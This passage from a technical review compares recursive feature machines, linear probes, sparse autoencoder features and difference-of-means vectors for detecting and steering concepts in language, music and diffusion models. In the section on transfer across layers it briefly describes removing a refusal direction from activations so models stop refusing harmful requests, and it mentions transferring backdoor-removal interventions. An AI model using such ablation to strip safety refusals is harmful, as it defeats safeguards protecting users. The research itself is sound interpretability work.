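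Both methods trained on 1,000 sentences, with 500 for validation and 500 for testing. These are the accuracies for Gemma 4 on the test sentences:

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, top eigenvector | 93.6% | 86.8% | 77.0% |
| RFM, average of five eigenvectors | 94.0% | 83.4% | 81.0% |
| Linear probe | 94.2% | 89.0% | 86.0% |
| Asking the model | 93.0% | 80.4% | 75.6% |

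The linear probe has the highest accuracy on all three subjects. Its lead over the top eigenvector is negligible for environmental content and could be noise for social content, but its 9-point lead on governance is clear (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). Across all four models, the probe was more accurate than the top eigenvector in all 12 comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. Five of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The probe also had the higher AUC in 11 of the 12.

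The linear probe also needed fewer labels. On Gemma 4, it had higher average accuracy on all three subjects with 250 labelled sentences than the top eigenvector had with 1,000.

This is a fair warning about using RFM directions in the simplest way, but the study gave the linear probe several advantages:

- *Combining layers.* A logistic regression learned how much weight to give each layer's probe. For the RFM, Hazenoot and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between activation and direction at each layer and took a plain average. With about 60 layers, this gives the least informative layers as much weight as the best ones.
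- *Choice of tokens.* The probe could use the last token, the average over all tokens or the maximum over all tokens, whichever did best on validation data. The RFM had only the last token.
- *Use of the predictor.* The cosine scores use only the RFM's directions. Its nonlinear predictor, which might classify better, plays no part.

The prompt wording also mattered. Both methods put each sentence into a prompt that asks about the subject, and the researchers chose the wording separately for each method. They later tried seven wordings for governance, using the last token for both methods. On Gemma 4, the accuracy of the RFM's top eigenvector ranged from 78.0% to 85.6%, and the probe's from 83.0% to 87.8%. The probe led by only 1.4 points with the RFM's best wording, but by 5 points on average across all seven. Much of the 9-point gap therefore came from the RFM's sensitivity to the prompt,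 which is a disadvantage because the best wording is hard to know in advance.

Hazenoot and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect how much of a text concerns a subject. They assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten relevant sentences, then correlated the score with the number of relevant sentences. For environmental content on Gemma 4, the rank correlation was 0.93 for a linear probe that averaged over tokens, 0.80 for one that used the last token and 0.41 for the average of five RFM directions. Yet the last-token probe and the RFM had been almost equally accurate on single sentences. Accurate detection evidently doesn't guarantee a good measure of degree, so graded scores need to be tested separately. Averaging over tokens suits this test because each sentence then contributes roughly in proportion to its length.

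On governance, a much simpler baseline did almost as well as the linear probe on Gemma 4. A logistic regression on the words and two-word phrases in each sentence reached 85.6% in cross-validation, compared with 86.1% for the probe in the same kind of test. On environmental and social content, the probe scored 5 to 7 points higher than the baseline. Such a baseline is very easy to test, and it shows how much of the task needs a language model.

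### Linear probes for hallucination

In the 2025 benchmarks, the RFM did better on average than linear methods at detecting hallucinations. Two studies from 2026 suggest that well-designed linear probes can do very well on this task.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes to small neural networks, another kind of nonlinear probe, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on a single layer. Their AUCs were within 0.01 of each other in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and both reached 0.998 on HaluEval with Llama 3.1 8B. That score may not be comparable with the 93.8% above, partly because Aiersilan included the passage supporting the right answer in the prompt.

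Scores this close to 1 leave little room for a nonlinear probe to do better. TruthfulQA, a set of questions with common misconceptions as wrong answers, is more informative because its AUCs were only 0.90 to 0.93. The neural networks' largest lead was 0.01. However, only 80 of each benchmark's 400 items were used for testing, so the study couldn't have reliably detected a small advantage. The 280 training items may also have been too few for a nonlinear probe to learn anything that a linear one couldn't.

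Probes with similar AUCs can still differ in accuracy. On a set of simple true and false statements, such as ones about capital cities, linear and neural network probes both had AUCs of at least 0.998, but the neural networks were 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. The linear probes ranked the statements almost perfectly, but the default threshold of 0.5 was wrong for their scores. Choosing the threshold on validation data would probably close most of this gap.

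*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a larger benchmark, RAGTruth. It contains responses that six language models wrote from documents they were given, and people have marked everything in the responses that the documents don't support. A separate language model reads the documents, the question and the response, and a logistic regression on its activations at a middle layer predicts whether the response contains an unsupported claim. With 15,090 training responses, the AUC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which of four models read the text. Asking the same models directly, with a single untuned prompt, gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73. The study didn't test a nonlinear probe, which might do better than the linear one.

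The probe's performance depended strongly on its penalty. With the software's default penalty, a logistic regression on all the coordinates fitted the training data almost perfectly but reached an AUC of only 0.79 to 0.85 on new responses. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the AUC to between 0.886 and 0.900. Projecting the activations onto the 512 directions in which they vary most worked almost as well without tuning.

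This casts doubt on part of the 2025 comparison, where Beaglehole and colleagues left logistic regression at its default settings. Tuning it on RAGTruth raised AUC by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. In the 2025 averages, the best single-layer RFM led logistic regression by 5 points of accuracy on hallucination and 4 points of F1 on the other tasks. The data and measures differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the untuned penalty could account for much of that lead. It explains less of RFM's lead over linear regression, whose penalty they did tune.

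Rathmayr and colleagues got an AUC at least 0.07 higher by averaging activations over all the tokens of the response than by using a single token, for every model and layer they tried. The 2025 detectors all used the last token. As with steering, the choice of tokens seems to matter more than the choice between an RFM and a linear probe.

High scores on one benchmark may come from features that happen to accompany hallucinations in that data. Longer responses have more opportunities for error, and on RAGTruth, length alone gives an AUC of 0.66. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the AUC of their best probe fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success. A similar check would be useful for the near-perfect results on HaluEval. The RAGTruth probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval without further training, scoring 0.84 to 0.94 on answers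 to questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although their training data had included summaries.

### When a nonlinear probe is worth using

In theory, an RFM can do better than a linear probe when a concept depends on several directions, as harmfulness plausibly does. But a linear probe that combines all the layers already uses a different direction at each layer, which may be why the RFM's large lead on AgentHarm almost disappeared when the layers were combined.

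The amount of training data probably also matters. The motivated-reasoning experiments had up to about 10,000 training examples for some benchmarks, more than the number of coordinates in an activation, and there the RFM usually did better. The ESG study had 1,000 examples for activations with at least 4,096 coordinates, and there the linear probe did better. This fits the theory, in which learning a nonlinear rule takes many more examples than learning a linear one. However, the studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only suggestive. Training both probes on increasing amounts of the same data would test this directly.

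Computing time is a weak argument against the RFM. In the ESG study, fitting the RFM for Gemma 4 took a median of 56 minutes per subject, while the linear probe took 93 minutes because of its repeated cross-validation. A nonlinear detector does need more computation to run than a linear one, since the kernel compares each new activation with every training example. With 10,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, that is about 41 million multiplications per layer, against 4,096 for a linear probe. But a language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it processes, so either detector adds little to the total computation.

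The larger drawbacks are the extra settings to tune and the sensitivity to the prompt. It is sensible to start with a linear probe, choosing the tokens, tuning the penalty and combining the layers, and then to keep an RFM only if it does better on held-out data across several random splits. Detecting motivated reasoning before the model starts writing is one of the more promising cases for the RFM. That comparison used single layers, so the next step would be to combine the layers for both methods and check whether the RFM still does better.

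## Comparison with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, whereas an RFM starts from labelled prompts for one concept. No published study appears to have tested the two on the same task, and in July 2026 Winninger called the comparison with other methods, especially SAEs, a main open question. The evidence so far is indirect and comes from separate experiments, in which some researchers compared SAE features with differences of means, linear probes and prompts, and others compared RFMs with much the same methods.

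### Costs and what each method can find

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 77 million activations. Running the model on that many tokens takes roughly $10^{18}$ operations. Winninger estimates that an RFM needs about $10^{15}$ for 1,000 prompts, and the same run supplies the activations for every layer. One SAE for one layer therefore takes roughly as much computation as directions for a thousand concepts. But few users train their own SAEs, because Google has released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia offers automatically written labels for the features.

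An SAE can find unexpected concepts but may have no feature for a concept someone needs. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favours common topics over rare ones. A larger SAE often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features has no natural limit, as Winninger points out. An RFM, by contrast, can return at most as many perpendicular directions as the activation has coordinates.

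### AxBench

The main evidence against SAE steering comes from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. The detection test added harder cases, such as texts that use a key word in a different sense.

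For steering, the researchers added a vector at a single layer while the model answered everyday instructions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. They tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others. The table shows scores averaged over the four layers.

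| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
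| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but this result covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction jointly for detection and steering.

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled data raised its detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering. Word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.914, so much of the detection task probably depends on vocabulary, and detection scores are weak evidence of how well any method reads activations.

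Difference of means beat the SAE feature on only 59% of concepts (counting ties as half). The choice of concepts both helped and hurt the SAEs. Every concept was the label of an existing feature, so the test included none that the SAEs had missed. But Neuronpedia's labels are often shallow or wrong. When a label is bad, the SAE feature does something other than what the label describes, but the supervised methods are unaffected because they train on examples written to fit the label. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels explain part of the SAEs' poor result.

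### Why shared baselines are weak evidence

AxBench didn't include an RFM, and neither Davarmanesh and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues included SAE features when they compared RFMs with other methods. Difference of means beat SAE features on AxBench and roughly matched or slightly trailed the RFM elsewhere. These results suggest that the RFM would beat SAE features, but they don't establish it because they come from separate evaluations.

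However, the shared baselines rank differently across benchmarks. On AxBench, the linear probe scored less than half as much as difference of means. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments with a fixed coefficient, logistic regression scored slightly higher than difference of means. If the ranking of two simple linear methods can change between benchmarks, the ranking of an RFM and an SAE feature could too.

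AxBench and the RFM studies differ in several ways that might affect their results. AxBench steers one layer, while the RFM studies steer all or nearly all layers. AxBench computes the difference of means over every token of the example texts, while the RFM studies use one token near the end of a prompt. Many AxBench concepts are words or narrow topics, while most of the RFM concepts are personas, styles and tasks.

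### Choosing better features

SAE researchers replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model produce certain words. The same feature seldom does both. In their example, a feature active on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" when they amplified it strongly.

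Their test for the second kind takes one run of the model. They first multiply the feature's direction by the model's readout matrix, which gives the 20 tokens it most promotes. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and find the highest-ranked of those tokens in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the *output score* is the increase in

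$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p .$$

This takes about six seconds per feature. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.1 gave these steering results on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, re-run by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, re-run with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
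| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain was present before they removed any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could explain that part of the gain.

The way Arad and colleagues averaged the scores probably contributed too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer, then averages across answers. Arad and colleagues average each score across answers first, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept. Both answers score 0 in AxBench. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower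 result, so the filtered SAE scores aren't comparable with the older scores for difference of means.

The filter also drops concepts, whereas the older scores cover all 500. A high average over the remaining concepts doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one that was dropped. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore measures steering against the share of concepts kept. On Gemma 2 2B, its own selection method did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. However, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by a related score, based on how a feature changes the model's confidence in the next token, improved average steering on three models.

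Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) replaced the automatic labels with human ones, taken from 11 Stack Exchange forums where users tag their posts with topics such as baseball. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They removed features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

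This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can steer toward an arbitrary concept, because the procedure starts from the features and keeps the concepts that fit them best. The LoRA score also comes from different concepts, and prompting did better on the new labels too, so those labels were probably easier. Labelled data helped here but not on AxBench, perhaps because Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept, even when none matched well.

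Finding the right feature remains hard even for capable AI agents. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents searched for features across 20 tasks. Kimi and Sol found features that steered the model towards real estate, while Opus 5 scored zero on that task. Opus 5 did better on the Spanish task, where most agents scored zero.

### One feature against a difference of means

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared a single SAE feature with the mean difference between activations for paired prompts. To find candidates, Xie listed the most active features at the last token with and without an instruction, and removed those that appeared in both lists. For maths, the strength started high and decayed as the model wrote, because a constant push made it repeat "Since Since Since". The scores are percentages:

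| Task | Model | Mean difference | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 2 2B | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | Gemma 2 9B | 56.0 | 70.8 |
| JSON format | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| All lower case | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| All capitals | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 65.5 | 81.6 |

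Neither method is consistently better. They performed about equally in ten languages. Xie concludes that SAE steering is better at maths, but the larger model scored higher on GSM8K with the other method, and its best scores on the two maths sets come from different decay rates. Starting the answer with one ordinary word did almost as well as the SAE feature, so the feature seems to have helped mostly by supplying a good first word. Starting with "Since" gave the smaller model 18.4% on GSM8K, and starting with "to" gave the larger one 68.3% on SVAMP.

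The formatting tasks show that a feature's label can reveal little about how well the feature steers a model. Steering with three features whose labels related to JSON produced valid output 44%, 26% and 0% of the time. The feature that worked best for capitals had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements, so a person searching the labels for "capital letters" would have missed it.

### Combining features

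A concept may be spread over many features, so it seems sensible to combine them. The simplest way is to take a difference of means in the SAE's feature space and convert it back. Let $z$ be the vector of feature activations, $W$ the matrix of feature directions and $e$ the part of the activation $x$ that the SAE fails to rebuild, so that $x = Wz + b + e$. With bars for averages and subscripts for prompts with and without the concept,

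$$W(\bar z_1-\bar z_0) = (\bar x_1-\bar x_0) - (\bar e_1-\bar e_0).$$

If we keep all the features, the result is the ordinary difference of means minus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE can improve on the ordinary difference of means only if the missing part was harmful, or if we drop or reweight some features.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reports results for steering Llama 3.1 8B into 32 languages. The ordinary difference of means scored 84.5 out of 100, and the SAE version scored 42.3. A linear probe scored 48.6 and prompts scored about 67. The survey cautions against attributing the gap between the two differences of means to reconstruction, because they came from different layers (20 and 25) and SAEs were available for only five layers.

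Morise's method, from November 2026, reweights the features. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is active in texts of the desired kind and $q_i$ how often it is active in the starting texts. The distance between the two sets is

$$D=\sum_i\Big[H\big(\tfrac{p_i+q_i}{2}\big)-\tfrac12H(p_i)-\tfrac12H(q_i)\Big],$$

where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. A feature that is equally common in both adds nothing, and one that is active 50% of the time in one set and 10% in the other adds 0.15. The method estimates how a small push would change all these frequencies. It then adds features one at a time, choosing the one that reduces $D$ most, and rejects those that would take the text too far from normal language.

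The model had to ask a question about a topic, and steering alone determined which of seven kinds of question it asked, such as one about causes or alternatives. When the new method steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 31, a judge model classified 94.6% of questions on average as the intended kind. An earlier method of combining SAE features reached 88.4% at the same layer, and a prompt reached 82.0%. At layer 20, the new method led the earlier one by less than one percentage point. The prompt scored lower mainly because it reached only 25.5% on questions about scope. On the other six kinds, it averaged 91%, compared with 95% for the new method at layer 31.

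These are each method's best scores over the strengths tried, so they are somewhat optimistic. Obtaining them also required 10,000 to 16,000 example texts for each kind of question, which removes the SAE's usual advantage of needing few labels. The theory of RFMs begins to apply when there are more examples than coordinates in an activation, as there are here for Llama 3.1 8B. Morise didn't test a difference of means on the raw activations, so we don't know whether the SAE was necessary.

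### What a fair test would look like

Gemma 2 9B would be a convenient model, since it has public SAEs and Beaglehole and colleagues have already steered it with RFMs. Half of the concepts could come from SAE labels and half from a list that people write without looking at the features, including some personas. A concept with no suitable SAE feature should count as a failure for the SAE and stay in the average.

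Every method should get the same labelled texts, perhaps 50, 200 and then 1,000 per concept. These texts would train the RFM and the linear probe, and would be used to choose one SAE feature or to weight several. The comparison should start with steering at the same single layer, using activations from the same tokens, and then move to steering at all layers. The number of settings tried should also be the same for each method.

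Researchers should tune the steering strength on separate prompts, over a range wide enough that the best value doesn't lie at the edge. The same judge should score every answer with the method hidden, and people should check a sample, because Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the AxBench judge gave zero to text that clearly matched the label. The test should also measure side effects. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for image models on the same labels and layer. It found that a linear classifier separated concepts best but often did more collateral damage than SAE directions.

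The experiment needs to include difference of means and a well-tuned linear probe. If all three methods beat the SAE, the RFM's advantage would probably come from the labels, with little due to the gradient outer product.

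## Transfer across layers, languages, models and media

Researchers use "transfer" for two different results. In the first, they take a direction learned in one setting and steer with it in another, such as a different language. In the second, they reuse only the method, collecting new labelled examples and learning a new direction from them. When the same direction works in both settings, the concept probably has a similar representation in each. The second result shows only that each setting has some usable direction, and the two directions may have nothing in common. Most of the evidence that RFMs work widely is of the second kind.

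### Layers

Hsu et al. and Beaglehole et al. learn a separate direction for each layer, so their success doesn't show that a direction learned at layer 12 would work at layer 20.

Directions from different layers can be compared because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors made from different sets of questions, each taken from the layer selected for that set. In one Gemma model, several of these vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of them. The vectors that didn't align generally came from layers 1 to 7, which suggests that the earliest layers are different. However, the questions changed along with the layer, so they may also explain the mismatch, and a high cosine doesn't guarantee that a vector will steer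 the model.

The work on refusal provides a more direct test of transfer between layers. Arditi and colleagues took a refusal direction from a single layer and removed it from the activations at every layer, which stopped models from refusing most harmful requests. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a direction from a layer where it means nothing may do little harm, so adding the same vector at every layer is a harder test.

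No published study appears to have applied an RFM direction from one layer at another. An easy test would be to steer all the layers with the direction from layer 16 and compare the result with using each layer's own direction. Computing the cosines between the existing directions would be even easier, and would show whether fitting an RFM 32 times produces 32 different vectors.

### Languages

Beaglehole and colleagues reported in the later version of their study that directions learned from English text also steer responses in other languages. Here a direction is reused across languages, whereas in their translation experiments the concept was the language itself. This transfer doesn't seem to require an RFM, because difference-of-means directions also transfer between languages.

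The most thorough test is *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* by Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026). They chose idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm, which one might expect to transfer badly because their wording differs so much between languages. For each of six languages, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation of literal image captions from that of figurative examples. They then gave four models a literal caption to continue and added a direction from a different language at one layer. A judge model decided whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

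Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and six showed a significant decrease. Averaged over models and target languages, the published rates are 11% without steering, 20% with the target language's own direction and 19% with directions from other languages. Directions from other languages therefore produced about nine tenths of the increase achieved with the target language's own direction.

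Transfer depends on the receiving language as well as on the direction. In Qwen3 8B, directions from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, while directions from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. Bengali's own direction hardly raised the rate in Bengali either, although the model used the intended figure there about a fifth of the time when the prompt asked for it. Testing only steering into Bengali might have led to the wrong conclusion that the directions were specific to one language.

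Liu and colleagues also averaged the directions from all the other languages. This average steered at least as well as the target language's own direction. When they removed the shared part from the language's own direction, the remainder steered worse. They take this as evidence of a partly shared direction, which seems right. But averaging reduces noise, so it would help even if every language had exactly the same direction. If five estimates each have a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction and their errors are independent, their average has a cosine of about 0.91. German may have gained especially from this, since its own directions for metaphor and irony came from only 200 figurative examples each, compared with up to 500 elsewhere.

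Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found much weaker transfer between languages, but their vectors represent something else. They subtracted the mean activation of English examples from that of the same examples in another language. They then showed a model six worked maths problems in English, followed by a question in the other language, and added the vector to part or all of the prompt. These are the average accuracies over 12 languages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

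| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| The question's language | 65.9% |
| The most similar other language | 63.6% |
| The least similar other language | 62.1% |
| Random | 62.4% |

A random vector produced more than a quarter of the 4.9-point improvement, so only about 3.5 points are specific to the language. The vector from the most similar language improved accuracy by 1.2 points more than the random vector did, which could easily be noise. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 84 questions per language, which would make the standard error of each average about 1.5 points.

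The two studies don't conflict, because metaphor can have the same direction in German and Chinese even though the languages themselves should have different directions.

Detection transfers across languages more reliably than steering. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write two million short stories in five languages, in matched pairs that differ in one concept, such as honesty or deception. They computed differences of means for 1,036 concepts using four of the languages and tested them on stories in the fifth. The median AUC was at least 0.997. Word counts alone separated the English stories with a median AUC of 0.986, so the task is easy within one language. But English words help little in classifying Mandarin stories, so a high score on an unseen language is more informative than one within English.

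It is less clear whether English has a special role. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that vectors from English text steered other languages better than vectors from those languages themselves, and concluded that the models choose certain words in English first. The strong results with Bengali directions show that English isn't the only good source, at least for figures of speech. No experiment has compared RFM directions with difference-of-means directions on the same concepts and languages. Without that comparison, successful transfer is evidence about the language model but not about the gradient outer product.

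### Models

A direction learned in one model usually has no meaning in another. The two models' activations may have different numbers of coordinates, and even if the numbers match, the 17th coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the 17th in the other.

Researchers get around this by learning a map. They run the same texts through models A and B and find the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best predict one model's activations from the other's:

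$$h_B \approx M h_A + b .$$

Suppose a linear map $M$ plus an offset converts model A's activations into model B's. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector for model B is $Mv_A$. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the offset to the steering vector too. This shifts every transferred vector by the same amount, whatever its concept, which could matter if the offset is large.

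Huang, Huang and colleagues (ACL 2025) use a linear map of this kind in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They report that steering vectors still control behaviour after the map is applied, that the map generalizes across concepts, and that vectors from smaller models can steer larger ones.

The generalization across concepts is the most important of these results. A map fitted on texts with and without a concept can learn directly from those texts how model B represents that concept, so successful transfer is hardly surprising. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting the map on neutral text with no concept labels.

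The earlier finding that larger models are easier to steer concerned directions learned in the large model itself, not directions transferred from a smaller one. Transfer has limited practical value for a single concept, because the same labelled prompts can be run through any model and an RFM finds a new direction in under a minute. Fitting a map between two models requires running both on a collection of texts, so it makes more sense for someone with hundreds of directions to move.

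Transferred vectors don't always work as well as native ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. They worked well for some languages but not others, with better results for more common ones. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well. However, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* reports successful transfer for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour.

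There is good reason to expect such maps to exist. Scherbakov and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of their 1,036 concept vectors within each of three models, a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma. For each concept, they compared its cosines with all the other concepts in one model to the same cosines in another, and found a median rank correlation of 0.987. If the cosines matched exactly, a rotation would map one model's directions onto the other's. All three models were given the same stories, so some of the agreement may come from shared wording.

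Steering vectors may transfer between closely related models without a map. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve maths performance and copied them unchanged between versions of the same model, such as the base, chat and maths versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The copied vectors helped in most cases. Fine-tuning apparently preserves much of the original coordinate system.

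No published study appears to have transferred an RFM direction from one model to another. Beaglehole et al. and Hsu et al. both steer several models, but they use the method to learn new directions in each one.

Moving an RFM direction would also raise a problem that doesn't arise with a difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains that a probe's weights need a different rule from a steering vector. A probe computes a score $w^\top h_A$, and getting the same score from model B's activations requires multiplying $w$ by the transpose of the map from B to A. Suppose model B is identical to model A except that its first coordinate is twice as large. The steering vector $(1,1)$ then becomes $(2,1)$, but the probe $(1,1)$ becomes $(\tfrac12,1)$, which is 37° away. The two rules give the same direction only when the map is a rotation, up to an overall change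 of scale.

An RFM direction comes from a predictor's gradients, which by the chain rule follow the same rule as probes. But researchers use the direction to steer, which calls for the rule for steering vectors. It isn't obvious which rule would work better, so it would be useful to test both.

### Music

A music model's activations have no known correspondence with Llama's, so researchers reuse only the method. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) applied RFMs to MusicGen-Large, a 48-layer text-to-music model. They learned directions from synthetic clips labeled with properties such as note or chord type, then steered the model as it generated music from 250 ordinary text descriptions.

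The best-known result is that accuracy for a target note rose from 0.23 to 0.82. The lower figure is for the weakest steering they tried, not for unsteered music, and guessing would give 0.08. The other properties improved much less:

| Property | Guessing | Detection, linear probe | Detection, RFM | Steering, weakest | Steering, strongest | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8% | 76% | 85% | 23% | 82% | 44% |
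| Chords | 25% | 83% | 98% | 27% | 34% | 27% |
| Intervals | 8% | 62% | 98% | 12% | 22% | 10% |
| Scales | 14% | 16% | 96% | 15% | 18% | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues also used RFM probes, trained on the same synthetic clips, to score the steered music, which is somewhat circular. They therefore checked the notes separately by measuring which pitch had the most energy in the audio. By that measure, steering raised accuracy from 18.5% to 66.5%, while naming the note in the prompt gave 36%. Steering clearly works for notes, but less well than the headline figures suggest.

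A linear probe could hardly detect scales, while an RFM detected them almost perfectly, one of the largest gaps between the two methods in any of these experiments. But steering towards a scale barely worked, and mentioning the scale in the prompt did slightly better. Strong nonlinearity may explain this, since the theory suggested it can make a concept easy for an RFM to detect but hard to steer towards with a single vector. This explanation fits chords less well, because a linear probe was right 83% of the time and steering was still weak. The probes may also be worse at recognizing chords and scales in realistic music than in the synthetic clips.

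As in language models, the choice of token mattered. Averaging activations over a whole clip instead of using only the last token raised the RFM's mean detection score from 0.78 to 0.94. The choice of layers mattered more than it did for the small Llama model. Steering all 48 layers equally made the audio noticeably worse, so Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to the layers with the best probes and steered at a random 30% of steps.

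The study compared steering with prompts, but not with steering along a direction from a linear probe or a difference of means. It shows that an RFM can find useful directions in a music model, but a simpler method might also find them.

### Images

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) does include such a comparison, though a very small one. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps until an image remains. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with models trained to generate images without being told what to show. They steered these models towards a class, such as hamsters, by adding an RFM direction to the activations of one part of the network. They also applied a separate correction to the pixels in the early, noisy steps.

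For four classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a classifier recognized the intended class in 75.8% of the images. An earlier method that computes gradients at every step reached 59.8% and took ten times as long per image. In a transformer-based diffusion model, the pixel correction alone reached 12.9%, and adding the RFM directions raised this to 61.3%.

The comparison with difference of means covers one class, the kuvasz, a large white dog. The classifier labelled 30.5% of the images generated with the RFM direction as kuvasz, compared with 6.2% for the difference of means. With 256 images per class, that is about 78 images and 16, so chance in generating the images can't explain the gap.

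A comparison on one class is weak evidence about the methods in general. The kuvasz was the hardest of the four classes, and most of the errors were other pale or similar-looking dogs. A difference of means might work well for a tandem bicycle, where the full method reached 97.7%. The result could also depend on the steering strength and the range of steps, which would need to be tuned separately for each direction. Comparing the methods on all four classes, with equal tuning for each method, would be a modest improvement, and using a few dozen classes would be much better.

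A linear probe is missing here too, and the theory in the same study suggests that it might do well. Wang and colleagues consider two classes with Gaussian distributions that have the same covariance $\Sigma$ and whose means differ by $\delta$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the AGOP of the ideal classifier has the top eigenvector

$$v \;\propto\; (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\delta .$$

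This is the direction of the best linear classifier, as in the earlier Gaussian example, so a well-tuned linear probe would find it too. As the noise grows, this direction approaches the difference of means.

The formula also implies that the direction should change little over a range of noise levels. Wang and colleagues tested this by learning one RFM direction at a single low noise level and using it throughout generation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, steering at all 100 steps gave 94.3% accuracy without the pixel correction. Steering only in the last 50 steps gave 90.2%, and steering only in the first 50, when the image is mostly noise, gave 24.2%. The direction therefore works at noise levels far from the one where they learned it, but not equally well at all of them.

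## Whether a direction that steers represents the concept

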